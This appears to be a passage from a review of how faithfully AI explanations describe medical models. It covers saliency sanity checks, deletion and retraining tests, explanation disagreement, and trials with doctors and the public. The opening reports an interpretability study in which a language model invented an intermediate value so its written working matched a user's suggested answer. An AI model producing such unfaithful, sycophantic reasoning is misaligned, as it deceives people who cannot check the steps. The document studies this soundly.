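They also used the method to study how a model follows a hint. The model had to work out the cosine of 23423, which it can't do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have got 4. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, so that the next step would produce the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written working changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model actually calculated the root and got the correct result whatever the user had suggested. The two written solutions would look equally sound to a reader who couldn't check the cosine.

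### Limits and later work

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The pre-eclampsia case has textbook symptoms and one obvious diagnosis. They warn against taking it as proof that people can trust a model's medical answers without an expert. They also say the method would very probably miss some computations that matter for safety.

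Some gaps come from the method's design. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. In the cosine example, the graph shows how the model used the hint but not why it attended to the hint. The method also doesn't explain why an internal feature stayed inactive, which a doctor would want to know when a model has overlooked a diagnosis.

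The method is also slow for a hospital ward. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. The method also requires the model's internals, which companies generally keep private when they sell access to a model, so a hospital can run hint tests on such a model but can't trace its computation.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal where Anthropic's researchers publish, adds attention to the graphs. This let the researchers confirm some hypotheses they could not check before, though many questions about attention remain open. Anthropic has also released tracing software that outsiders can use on open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

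### Can a doctor use an unfaithful rationale?

A doctor might reply that none of this matters much when treating patients. Colleagues can't trace their own brain activity either, and a doctor judges a colleague's argument by whether it fits the patient. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They prompted language models to imitate doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and argue that the resulting rationale lets a doctor judge whether the answer is likely to be correct.

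For many uses, a model's stated reasons are useful as an argument about the patient, which can be sound even if it played no part in producing the model's answer. When a model suggests pre-eclampsia because of the patient's blood pressure, the doctor can measure the pressure again, test the urine for protein and recall the relevant guidelines. If the claims are true and support the diagnosis, the diagnosis is well founded. A rationale can also remind a tired doctor of a condition they had overlooked. Heat maps and lists of weights are much harder to use this way because they contain no claims about the patient that a doctor could test.

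The reply is weaker when the text leaves out the factor that decided the answer. Suppose a language model has wrongly learned that asthma protects people with pneumonia. It advises sending a young asthmatic home and writes that the patient is under 65 and has normal blood pressure. The doctor confirms both statements and agrees, without learning that the advice depended on the asthma. True statements chosen to fit a conclusion can support a wrong answer almost as well as a right one, and checking each statement won't reveal what is missing. The doctor would have to form an independent view of the case, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Randomised trials, rather than tests of faithfulness, can show whether doctors do this in practice.

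Patients are in a worse position than doctors to judge a model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an internet forum. The doctors distinguished clearly between the models on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The sample is small, but the result fits the worry that people without medical training judge a rationale by how it reads because they can't check its claims.

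Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a proposal to ground a model's answers in documents it retrieves, so a doctor could read the guideline cited for a recommendation. The guideline may show that the recommendation is right, but not that the model relied on it, since the model might have made the same recommendation without it.

A doctor can test whether a stated reason mattered without seeing inside the model. If the rationale cites a blood pressure of 162/98, they can change the reading to 118/76 in a copy of the record and ask again in a new conversation. They should repeat both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the advice doesn't change, the reading may still have counted alongside other evidence, but it wasn't decisive. The doctor can use the same procedure to test a factor the rationale doesn't mention, such as asthma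 or the diagnosis in a referral letter, if they think to try it.

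## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

When researchers tested the reasons that language models give, they could plant a hint, so they knew what had changed the answer. For most predictions, nobody knows the true reason, so a heat map that highlights part of the left lung cannot be checked against it. A doctor can check a counterfactual by running the model once more on the changed input. A heat map is harder to check because it gives every pixel a number, and few users could say what result would prove one of those numbers wrong.

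People tend to judge explanations by whether they make medical sense. *ViTCNN* reports that a specialist reviewed some Grad-CAM and LIME explanations of a network that diagnoses several diseases in women, and confirmed that they matched known signs of disease. The paper concludes that the network relies on medically meaningful regions and not on the background. This doesn't follow, because the maps would look just as good if the methods tended to highlight conspicuous tissue regardless of what the network had used. And a map that highlights a metal marker looks wrong to a radiologist, although it may accurately describe a bad network.

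A plausible explanation does most harm when the prediction is wrong. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from earlier work in which explanations for male patients correctly show that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, so doctors override its mistakes. The explanations for female patients list sensible medical signs, so doctors accept wrong predictions and misdiagnose more women. An expert who judged the explanations by how sensible they look would prefer the ones for women.

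### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a network's predictions should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back in 17 steps. After each step, they recomputed the heat maps and measured how closely the new maps resembled the originals.

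Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random, so nobody could use them to find a fault in the network. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

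In the integrated-gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled. With signs included, the rank correlation between the new and original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so features of the photograph itself appear in the map, and someone who only looked at the map could have missed the change.

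Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a heat map for a CT scan looked the same whether the network had been trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a recent veterinary study, found that one method, LeGrad, partly failed the test. Randomising only the last block of a network changed the predicted class in between a third and two thirds of the images, yet LeGrad's maps kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. The maps did change once the researchers randomised the rest of the network. A second kind of map passed, but the researchers call passing "a weak guarantee" because the test doesn't show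 whether a map falls on a lesion.

Passing the test doesn't show that the map is right about the network either. Suppose a faulty program computes the Shapley values for the toy pneumonia model, then switches the values for age and blood pressure. For the older patient with low blood pressure and asthma, it reports 25 for age and 20 for blood pressure instead of 20 and 25, while asthma stays at −4. The program would still pass, because its output would change whenever the model's weights changed.

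### Deleting the features ranked highest

A deletion test uses the explanation's own ranking. The tester removes the feature ranked highest, runs the model, removes the next one, and so on. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. A common score is the average fall over K steps:

AOPC = (1/K) Σ [f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎)]

Here x₍ₖ₎ is the case after k deletions, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". For the toy patient, whose risk is 46, deleting blood pressure, then age, then asthma lowers the risk by a cumulative 35, 45 and 41 points, an average of 40.3. The opposite order gives −4, 26 and 41, an average of 21. The test scores the first ranking higher, as it should. But it uses only the order, so it gives 40.3 both to the Shapley values (20, 25 and −4 for age, blood pressure and asthma) and to the removal scores (30, 35 and −4).

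Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared deletion scores with pathologists' judgement. The study used three networks to look for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes in small squares cut from tissue images. Pathologists had outlined the cancer in 2,847 squares. The overlap in the table is the area marked by both the map and the pathologists, divided by the area marked by either. It is for the most accurate network, while the deletion score is an average over all three. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by weighting each location separately.

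| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Deletion score (AOPC) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways to divide the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ produces the maps closest to the pathologists' outlines, but SHAP does best on the deletion test, so a hospital's choice between them would depend on which measure it used. The difference in deletion scores is modest, and SHAP has some advantage on that test because it itself estimates what happens when features are missing. More seriously, Costa da Silva measured overlap only on squares of cancer that the networks had classified correctly. The figures therefore don't show what the maps look like when a network is wrong, which is when a pathologist most needs them.

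Costa da Silva also found that the more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, with a correlation of 0.81, and took this as indirect evidence that the networks learned real signs of cancer. That evidence is thin because it comes from only three networks from one benchmark.

Deletion also creates images unlike any in the network's training data, so the output may fall even if the missing pixels didn't matter. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from the images, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times at each level of deletion, so the test takes a lot of computation.

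*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to a standard collection of small photographs. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until the 70 per cent of pixels ranked most important had been removed. For Grad-CAM and three other methods, accuracy dropped sooner.

This result counts against the first group, but it doesn't prove that their maps were false. The retrained network is a new model, and it can learn to use whatever information remains. For example, the old model might have relied entirely on blood pressure, while the hospital records also included the red wristbands that mark low blood pressure. If a tester deletes the blood pressure readings, the new model can use the wristbands and be just as accurate. The ROAR paper itself notes that accuracy might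 not fall until all the features that carry the same information are removed.

A good ROAR score can mislead too. The researchers who found the 70 per cent result suspected that Grad-CAM had scored well because its maps are smooth. When they blurred their own method's maps, its score rose to a similar level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A developer could therefore improve the score by blurring the maps, without learning anything more about the network.

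Deletion tests are more convincing when they target one particular feature. *Leakage-Controlled Classification of Dataset-Derived Ordinal p53-Signature Size Categories in Fallopian-Tube Immunohistochemistry* describes a model that grades tissue samples in which a stain marks a protein linked to cancer. Attention maps, which show how heavily the model weighted each part of an image, placed under 3 per cent of their weight on the stained areas and never peaked there. Yet when the researchers digitally removed the stain, the model's predicted probabilities changed noticeably. A pathologist who trusted the maps would have thought the stain hardly mattered. The researchers treat the result as exploratory, partly because a program rather than a pathologist had located the stain.

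### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can check an explanation against the true reason by building a model whose reason they know. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes how. Researchers first reassign the labels to weaken their link with the original images, then add a mark, such as a watermark, that matches the new labels. If they only added a watermark to every X-ray that shows disease, the network might still use the anatomy.

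Suppose a hospital labels 1,000 X-rays "disease" or "healthy" by tossing a coin, adds a watermark to those labelled "disease", and trains a network on them. On new images made in the same way, the network would be right about half the time if it ignored the watermark. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, it must be using the watermark, and a faithful heat map for a marked image should highlight it. The correct map for an unmarked image is less obvious, because the network is responding to the watermark's absence.

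In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) used a similar approach, training models so that a feature was known to matter more in some than in others. Some attribution methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features.

Researchers disagree about how well explanations reveal planted shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested three classes of explanation and found that they revealed the shortcut only sometimes, even when the researchers were looking for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model uses a shortcut, even one that nobody knows about in advance. A statistical comparison of many explanations may detect a pattern that a radiologist looking at one heat map would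 never notice, so both results can be true, but the first matters more for the radiologist.

A method that passes a watermark test has found a shortcut that was strong, confined to one place and easy to see. The network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays could identify the scanner model, and the traces of a scanner may be spread faintly over the whole picture. Passing the test gives little reason to expect that a method's heat maps will reveal such traces.

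### Repeating the explanation after a tiny change

If two patients are nearly identical and get the same score, a doctor would expect nearly the same explanation. To test whether a method meets this expectation, researchers change the input slightly, check that the prediction stays the same, and compare the explanations. With methods that sample at random, such as LIME, they should also repeat the calculation with different random seeds, since a fixed seed like the Sepsis ImmunoScore's would hide any variation.

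Integrated gradients can move all the credit from one input to another when the inputs barely change and the output stays the same. This happens with the earlier model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, here test results with a baseline of zero. For a patient with results of 1.00 and 1.01, the first test gets a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. If the results are 1.01 and 1.00, the scores are 0 and 1. The output is 1 in both cases, and each test's Shapley value stays at ½.

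Shapley values are more stable here, but no more faithful to the model's behavior near these patients. For the first patient, a small rise in the first result would raise the output, but a small rise in the second would not. Integrated gradients jumps because the model's behavior changes at that point. Stability is also easy to achieve without being useful, since a program could give every patient the same list of reasons.

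Explanations can also change when a hospital retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the wristband example, one trained model may rely on blood pressure and another, equally accurate, on wristbands. A ranking that puts the same feature first for both models is unfaithful to at least one of them. A ranking that follows each model is unstable, because it changes when the hospital switches models, and one that leaves the two features tied is incomplete.

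### Checking surrogates and counterfactuals

A tester can measure a surrogate's local fidelity by generating cases similar to the patient's, running the surrogate and the black box on each, and counting how often their predictions match. The tester doesn't need to know the black box's true reasons, because it gives a prediction for any case. Even LORE's trees sometimes gave a different prediction from the black box on the case they were meant to explain.

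Two different explanations can both have perfect fidelity. With different weightings, LIME produced two formulas for the toy patient, one giving age 20 points and the other 30. If the hospital admits everyone with a risk of 30 or more, both formulas reproduce its decision for all eight kinds of patient, so both have a fidelity of 100 per cent. Yet the first gets every patient's risk wrong by 5 points. Testers should compare risk scores as well as decisions to catch such errors. Fidelity may also differ between groups of patients, which an average over all patients would conceal. Cornelis and colleagues cite an earlier study that found such differences.

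Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to check. The usual measure, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), is the share of proposed changes that do alter the model's prediction. A change that alters the prediction isn't necessarily the smallest possible, one that a real patient could make, or one that would improve the patient's health.

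### When methods disagree

An organisation that can't tell which explanation is right might compute several and hope they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often they do. Of 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about whether the top features matched, followed by whether the features had the same sign and the same order.

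The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two methods each list five features and share three, their agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it also has the same position in both lists.

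The methods disagreed most about text. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was higher on those data, but they have only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. Two random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71.

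The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, agreed on 95 per cent of the top features. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rankings were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.001). Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how finely a method divides the input.

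Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published, and about another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. The paper's best-known figure, that 86 per cent of practitioners rely on arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements, comes from 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two would try to measure fidelity. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, but their answers are still worrying.

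Two methods can give different explanations without either being wrong. Removal and Shapley values gave age different scores in the toy model because they measure different things. The danger is that someone picks the explanation they like without finding out what it measures.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that their explanations are true to the model. Costa da Silva suggests marking regions as high-confidence for pathologists when at least two of three methods highlight them, but methods can share a flaw. With both integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input, features of the photograph itself appear in the maps, so the maps can match for reasons unrelated to the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make a model easier to explain, but it also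 lets a developer choose agreement in advance. Krishna and colleagues note from earlier research that explanations can also be manipulated to make a biased model look harmless.

### Why a sum can mislead about a change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, using a feature's positive score to infer that raising the feature would raise the risk can be no better than guessing. Doctors naturally read positive scores this way.

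An invented example with a single measurement shows why. The baseline value is 0 and the patient's value is 6. Three models predict a risk, in per cent, and each follows a straight line between the values shown:

| Measurement | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 5 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| 6 (patient) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| **Attribution** | **+30** | **+30** | **−40** |

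With only one feature, an attribution that sums to the difference from the baseline must equal that difference, so P and Q both get +30. Yet if the measurement rises from 6 to 7, the risk rises by 5 points in P and falls by 20 in Q. A doctor who sees only "+30" would have to predict the same change for both models and would be wrong about at least one. R behaves exactly like P between 5 and 7, but its attribution is −40. The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, and the baseline may be far from any value this patient's measurement could reach.

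The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction at the baseline, and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get alone. Suppose someone uses such scores to decide between two possible behaviors near the patient, such as rising and falling. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the chances of a correct answer for each of the two, in the worst case. Then

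sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss, which is right half the time for either behavior, already reaches 1.

The result depends on several assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that bend, like Q and R. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal the response. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes under discussion. Features must vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof could be adapted to features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the toy model's yes-or-no features. It also assumes that the user knows nothing about the model except the scores.

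The theorem concerns the worst case, so its result might not hold for the models people actually train. The researchers checked this with networks trained on five data tables and three image collections. They tested whether SHAP and integrated gradients could predict if raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. Both methods performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets came from patient care, and the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is a harsh test of a heat map.

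The score of +30 is correct by SHAP's own definition, because it is the difference between this patient's risk and the baseline's, and SHAP only divides up that difference. But people use the scores to answer another question. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The score is also zero when a model's predicted risk rises from the baseline and then returns to its starting level at the patient's own value, however steeply it is falling there.

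Running the model directly on altered cases avoids the problem. One run at 7 distinguishes P from Q. To find out whether any small change in a feature matters, a tester can try n random values and look for an effect. This never raises a false alarm, and if the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change tried and ε is the smallest effect worth detecting. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. The cost rises steeply when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten watermark pixels would need about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90 per cent. Plain gradients also escape the theorem, but only for sufficiently small changes.

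### What to check before users see an explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues compare explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray shows a broken bone and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither shows a doctor the patient's overall health. The researchers recommend that developers and users first agree on one narrow question and then test whether the method answers it. The nurse who doubts a pressure reading needs only one run of the model with a normal reading.

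If the hospital still wants heat maps, it should randomise the network's weights and reject any method whose maps barely change. It can then plant shortcuts it has reason to fear, such as metal markers or text at the edge of an X-ray, and see whether its own radiologists notice them in the maps. The tests should cover a large set of patients, not a few attractive examples. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* tested the maps for all 47 of its test patients, comparing the share of each map that fell inside the lesion with the lesion's share of the image, which is the score expected from an uninformative map. The researchers still warn that their checks don't prove that the maps identify medically meaningful structures.

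The test set must include wrong predictions, and the hospital should report the results separately for groups such as men and women. Cornelis and colleagues prove that adding personal information to a model can improve explanations for one group and worsen them for another while accuracy stays the same for both. The hospital must repeat the tests after the model is retrained, because the new version may rely on different features.

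Some checks are fast enough to run for every patient. The program can compare the surrogate's score with the model's, try each counterfactual on the model, and repeat any random sampling with new random numbers. If the top reasons change between repetitions, the program should take more samples or show no reasons.

A carmaker can run the same weight test on the network that finds pedestrians and vehicles in camera images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests to such networks. To check a specific suspicion, it is better to change recorded images directly. Chen, Li and colleagues give the example of a network that may detect a tennis racket only because a person is in the picture. If engineers suspect that their network relies partly on the crosswalk to recognise pedestrians, they can erase the crosswalk from many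 recordings and count how many pedestrians the network then misses. Erasing equally large pieces of ordinary road as well would help show whether the network is only reacting to the editing.

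## Do explanations help doctors and patients decide better?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still fail to improve a doctor's decisions, or make them worse. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give people explanations and count their mistakes. They have done this with specialists, family doctors, medical students and people with no medical training, and the results seem to conflict. Some of the conflict reflects real differences between the people tested, and some comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

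### What a sound test needs

A test of explanations should compare a model's advice with and without them, because the advice alone may produce most of the improvement. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's predictions. The researchers added explanations only in a third stage, so they could separate the effect of the explanations from the 7.8-day improvement that the predictions had already produced.

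The test also needs cases in which the model is wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians X-rays and a suggested diagnosis for each. Some physicians also saw marks on the image, and the researchers said the advice came sometimes from an AI and sometimes from a human radiologist. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was said to come from an AI and the image was marked. But all the advice was correct, so anyone who copied it without looking at the X-ray would have had a perfect score. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the researchers left the question of how to avoid blind over-reliance to later work.

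Overall accuracy can mislead even when the test includes wrong predictions, because it mixes two opposite effects. Suppose a model is right in a share p of the cases. If its advice adds G points to people's accuracy in those cases and takes away L points in the rest, the overall change is

change = p × G − (1 − p) × L

People who accept whatever the model proposes have a large G and a large L. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Researchers need to count the two separately because an explanation can reduce one and increase the other.

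Studies of explanations should also measure how confident people are in their decisions, and check whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A doctor who is wrong but unsure may order another test or ask a colleague, which a doctor who feels certain probably won't do.

A rarer control is to show clinicians deliberately faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes doing this in ten cases for a model that recommends insulin doses, by shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled and real explanations, the content of the explanations isn't what helps them.

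### Lay people, students and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that met most of these requirements, with 623 members of the public, 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

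Each member of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly ten. They randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The simplest showed the model's prediction and its confidence. Each of the other three added either a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images. Some participants judged each photograph before they saw the advice, and others saw it immediately.

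The table gives the change from the public's accuracy without AI, in percentage points:

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures from the published article for the text and the same 14.6-point loss for the prediction alone.

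Every addition made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and text had the largest effect. Text still helped overall because the model was usually right: (10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1 is about 7.7. If the gains and losses stayed the same for a worse model, text would beat the plain prediction when the model was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. Below about 61 per cent, people would do better with no advice of either kind, so by this calculation text is the better choice whenever showing advice helps at all.

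That conclusion is too favorable to text. People might well rely less on a model they saw making many mistakes, which would change the gains and losses. The overall differences between the four displays were also not statistically significant. There is better support for the finding that text does more harm when the model is wrong. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the estimated loss from wrong advice was 4.8 points larger with text than with the plain prediction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

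The calculation also weights all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Across the four displays, AI advice mostly helped the public avoid false alarms, raising their accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 points. Since half the photographs showed melanomas and the overall gain was 6.1 points, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point.

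GPT-4V wrote its paragraph to support a prediction that a separate network had already made. When the network misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, the text described one half of the mole as not matching the other. The text rarely described signs that were completely absent. More often it cited features that were only partly present or hard to see, which a lay person could not judge. When the network was right, people also did better with text than with heat maps or similar photographs, and this difference was larger for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

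The program showed only similar photographs with the same label as its prediction, so people could not use them to spot a mistake. The experiment doesn't show how people would have responded if the program had shown the closest matches regardless of diagnosis.

The doctors had a harder task, naming up to three possible diseases from a photograph, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the prediction with text by 17.7. On average, clinicians did best with no explanation, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), so it is weak evidence that adding the text made the doctors less accurate.

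Wrong advice barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the doctors started with only about one right answer in nine and so had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis had deferred to the model, but their score didn't change.

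The researchers gave the medical students the same task to find out whether training mattered. More students than doctors were "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the model was right. However, someone who ignores the model but doesn't recognise the disease also fits this definition, and students know fewer diseases than doctors. The same problem affects the finding that deferential members of the public were less accurate before they saw any advice, at 65.8 per cent against 72.5 per cent.

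Text did seem to give the doctors a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. When the model was wrong, text made the public's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. The doctors may have checked the text against medical knowledge that lay people mostly lacked.

### Step-by-step text for radiologists

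*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for text explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists assessed 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which the researchers had asked for a diagnosis, for a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or for a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

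| Advice | Model's first diagnosis right, per cent | Radiologists' gain over no AI, points | Followed a wrong first diagnosis, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75 | 5.0 | 25 to 31 |
| Five diagnoses | 65 | 2.5 | 63 to 80 |
| Step by step | 80 | 12.2 | 30 |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step text was also 7.2 points better than the short answer and 9.7 points better than the list.

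The three groups received different diagnoses as well as different explanations. GPT-4 was right in about 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the short answer and 13 for the first item on the list. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows it by up to 5 percentage points, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point lead. The short answer also averaged 63 words and sometimes included a few reasons, so it wasn't a pure prediction.

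When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, expertise and computer skills, step-by-step text led the short answer by 7.0 points and the list by 3.9, but neither lead was still statistically significant. When they adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group stayed ahead of both other groups. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step text, 95.8 with the list and 89.6 with the short answer.

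As Spitzer and colleagues point out, this last comparison leaves out the cases in which AI made the most difference. But in those cases the format changed the diagnosis or the correctness of the explanation, so we can't use them to measure how the format alone affects a reader. A hospital that only wants more correct diagnoses could still benefit from asking the model for step-by-step reasoning, even if its doctors never read the steps.

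The researchers think that step-by-step text worked by helping radiologists to spot errors, but their figures don't show this advantage over the short answer. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4 per cent of the time and the short answer 30.6 per cent. They followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list, perhaps because five named diseases look like a complete set and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

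GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so the radiologists would have done better on these 20 cases by always accepting its answer. When a model is more accurate than the doctors using it, an explanation can still help, mainly by persuading them to accept right answers, but it may also persuade them to accept wrong ones.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI model in a 2023 trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Some predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Defenders of explanations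 would expect explanations to expose this kind of fault.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points and that explanations did not mitigate the effect. The ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points compared with clinicians working without AI, so much of the gain may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

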